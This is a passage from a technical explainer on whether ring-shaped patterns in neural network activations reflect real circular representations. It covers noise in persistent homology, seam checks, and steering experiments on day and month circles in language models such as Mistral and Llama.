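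Both theorems start from the embeddings and identify the distribution that makes unknown quantities easiest to predict. They don't address whether the embedding has the same shape as the data. Suppose an encoder wraps a straight corridor once around a circle and covers the circle evenly. The nearest-neighbour result applies to quantities that vary smoothly over the circle, but position along the corridor jumps from one end of its range to the other where the corridor's ends meet. Averaging the neighbours there would place the animal near the middle of the corridor.

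The nearest-neighbour theorem also doesn't cover line segments. It compares distributions on closed surfaces, which have no edges, and on unlimited flat space, whereas a segment has two ends. A uniform ring can therefore be optimal by the theorem's criterion even when the data lie along a line and a segment would represent them faithfully.

### Looking for the loop in the original activations

All the checks so far pass the activations through a trained encoder. The researcher can avoid this by computing Betti numbers from the original vectors. However, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, found that in high dimensions the standard calculation becomes very sensitive to noise and fails to detect the correct topology.

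For example, suppose a ring of radius 1 lies in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every coordinate of each point. The noise adds about $2 \times 4096 \times \sigma^2$ to the squared distance between any two points. For $\sigma = 0.1$ this is about 82, so even points from the same place on the ring end up about 9.05 apart. The loop fills in when points a third of the way round from each other connect, at a distance of about $\sqrt{3 + 82} \approx 9.22$. The loop therefore persists over a range of distances only about 0.16 wide, compared with 1.73 without noise, and each distance varies by about 0.1 by chance.

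Damrich and colleagues link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure distances through the resulting network. One of their measures, effective resistance, treats every link as an electrical resistor. Two points are close if many short routes connect them, so a few accidental links matter less. With such distances, they could detect the correct topology despite the noise and found the loops that the cell cycle produces in gene activity measurements from single cells.

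A researcher can also examine the seam directly by dividing the plotted ring into equal arcs, averaging the original activations in each arc, and measuring the distance between neighboring averages. Averaging 100 activations makes the noise ten times smaller. The distances should all be similar if the loop is real, but if the ring is a wrapped line, the distance across the seam should be much larger than the rest because the seam joins the line's two ends. One large distance could also mean that the activations change quickly along part of a real loop, so the researcher should check whether any activations lie in the gap.

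PCA also reduces the noise, without relying on pairs or repulsion. It can still mislead, because the first two components may show a long, curved path as a horseshoe with its ends close together. The distance between the ends should therefore be calculated from many components, not just the two plotted.

A loop in a network's activations doesn't always mean that the variable it represents is circular. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position runs from a wall on the left to a goal on the right, so the positions form a line. The activations nevertheless formed a closed curve, because the network gave the visually distinctive scenes at the wall and at the goal similar activations.

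### Changing the activations inside a model

The checks on activations can establish that a loop exists, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the model's position on the loop and watch its output. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) did this for days of the week and months of the year in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

Engels and colleagues first found the loops without a contrastive encoder. They took the directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from a language model's activations and grouped those that pointed in similar ways. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the result with PCA. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months appeared in order around circles.

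Next, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 day questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The intervention on the days had four steps:

1. Reduce the activations at the word for the day to their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these components to a circle, with the seven days at equal angles.
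3. Move the activation to the point on the circle for a different day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions.
4. Let the model continue, and measure whether it now favours the answer for the new day.

In the early layers, changing the activation's position on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a question about the new day. The plane of the circle therefore contained most of the information about the day that the model used.

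Fitting a linear map to a circle can produce a ring even when the data doesn't contain one. If the seven days had unrelated positions in five dimensions, the fit would still account for about 5/7, or 71%, of the circle's variation on average. For twelve months, it would account for about 42%. Engels and colleagues addressed this by repeating their experiment in a plane from the sparse autoencoder, which they had found without using the order of the days. At layer 8 of Mistral, the effect, measured in the model's raw scores, was 2.01 for the autoencoder plane and 2.58 for the plane fitted to a circle. When they applied both planes at layer 6, the autoencoder plane still had an effect of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost none.

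They also placed the activation at points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. In a separate test without intervention, phrases for very early or very late on a given day landed between that day and its neighbour, which suggests a continuous loop rather than just seven clusters arranged in a ring.

GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly. A model can therefore have these circles without being able to use them for the obvious task.

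Wurgaft and colleagues compared closed and open paths in one language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and looked at the results with PCA. Days and months formed loops, while letters of the alphabet and people's ages formed open curves. As a control, the open curves show that the procedure doesn't close every sequence.

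Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the model's activation from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight line cut across the middle, and the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. To measure this, they added up how far the model's answers differed from those it gives without interference.

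| Values | Shape | Straying along the curve | Straying in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Loop | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | Loop | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | Open curve | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | Open curve | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of answers and searching for activations that would produce it. The paths they found followed the fitted curves much more closely than straight lines did, though not perfectly. When the answers were days, $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

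These experiments support only the particular loops they tested in particular models, not a similar-looking ring that a contrastive encoder produces from other activations. To test such a ring, a researcher could average the activations from each arc of the plot and steer the model along the path through those averages, including across the suspected seam. If the two sides of the seam are neighbours in the model's representation, the output should change as gradually there as elsewhere on the ring. If the ring is a wrapped line, the output should jump at the seam, because that step joins the line's two ends.

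The arcs need to be narrow, since an arc that crosses the seam would average activations from both ends. The researcher also needs a task whose output shows the model's position on the ring. For days of the week, the researcher can read the position from the answer, but for the emotional tone of a story, they would have to judge whole passages of text.
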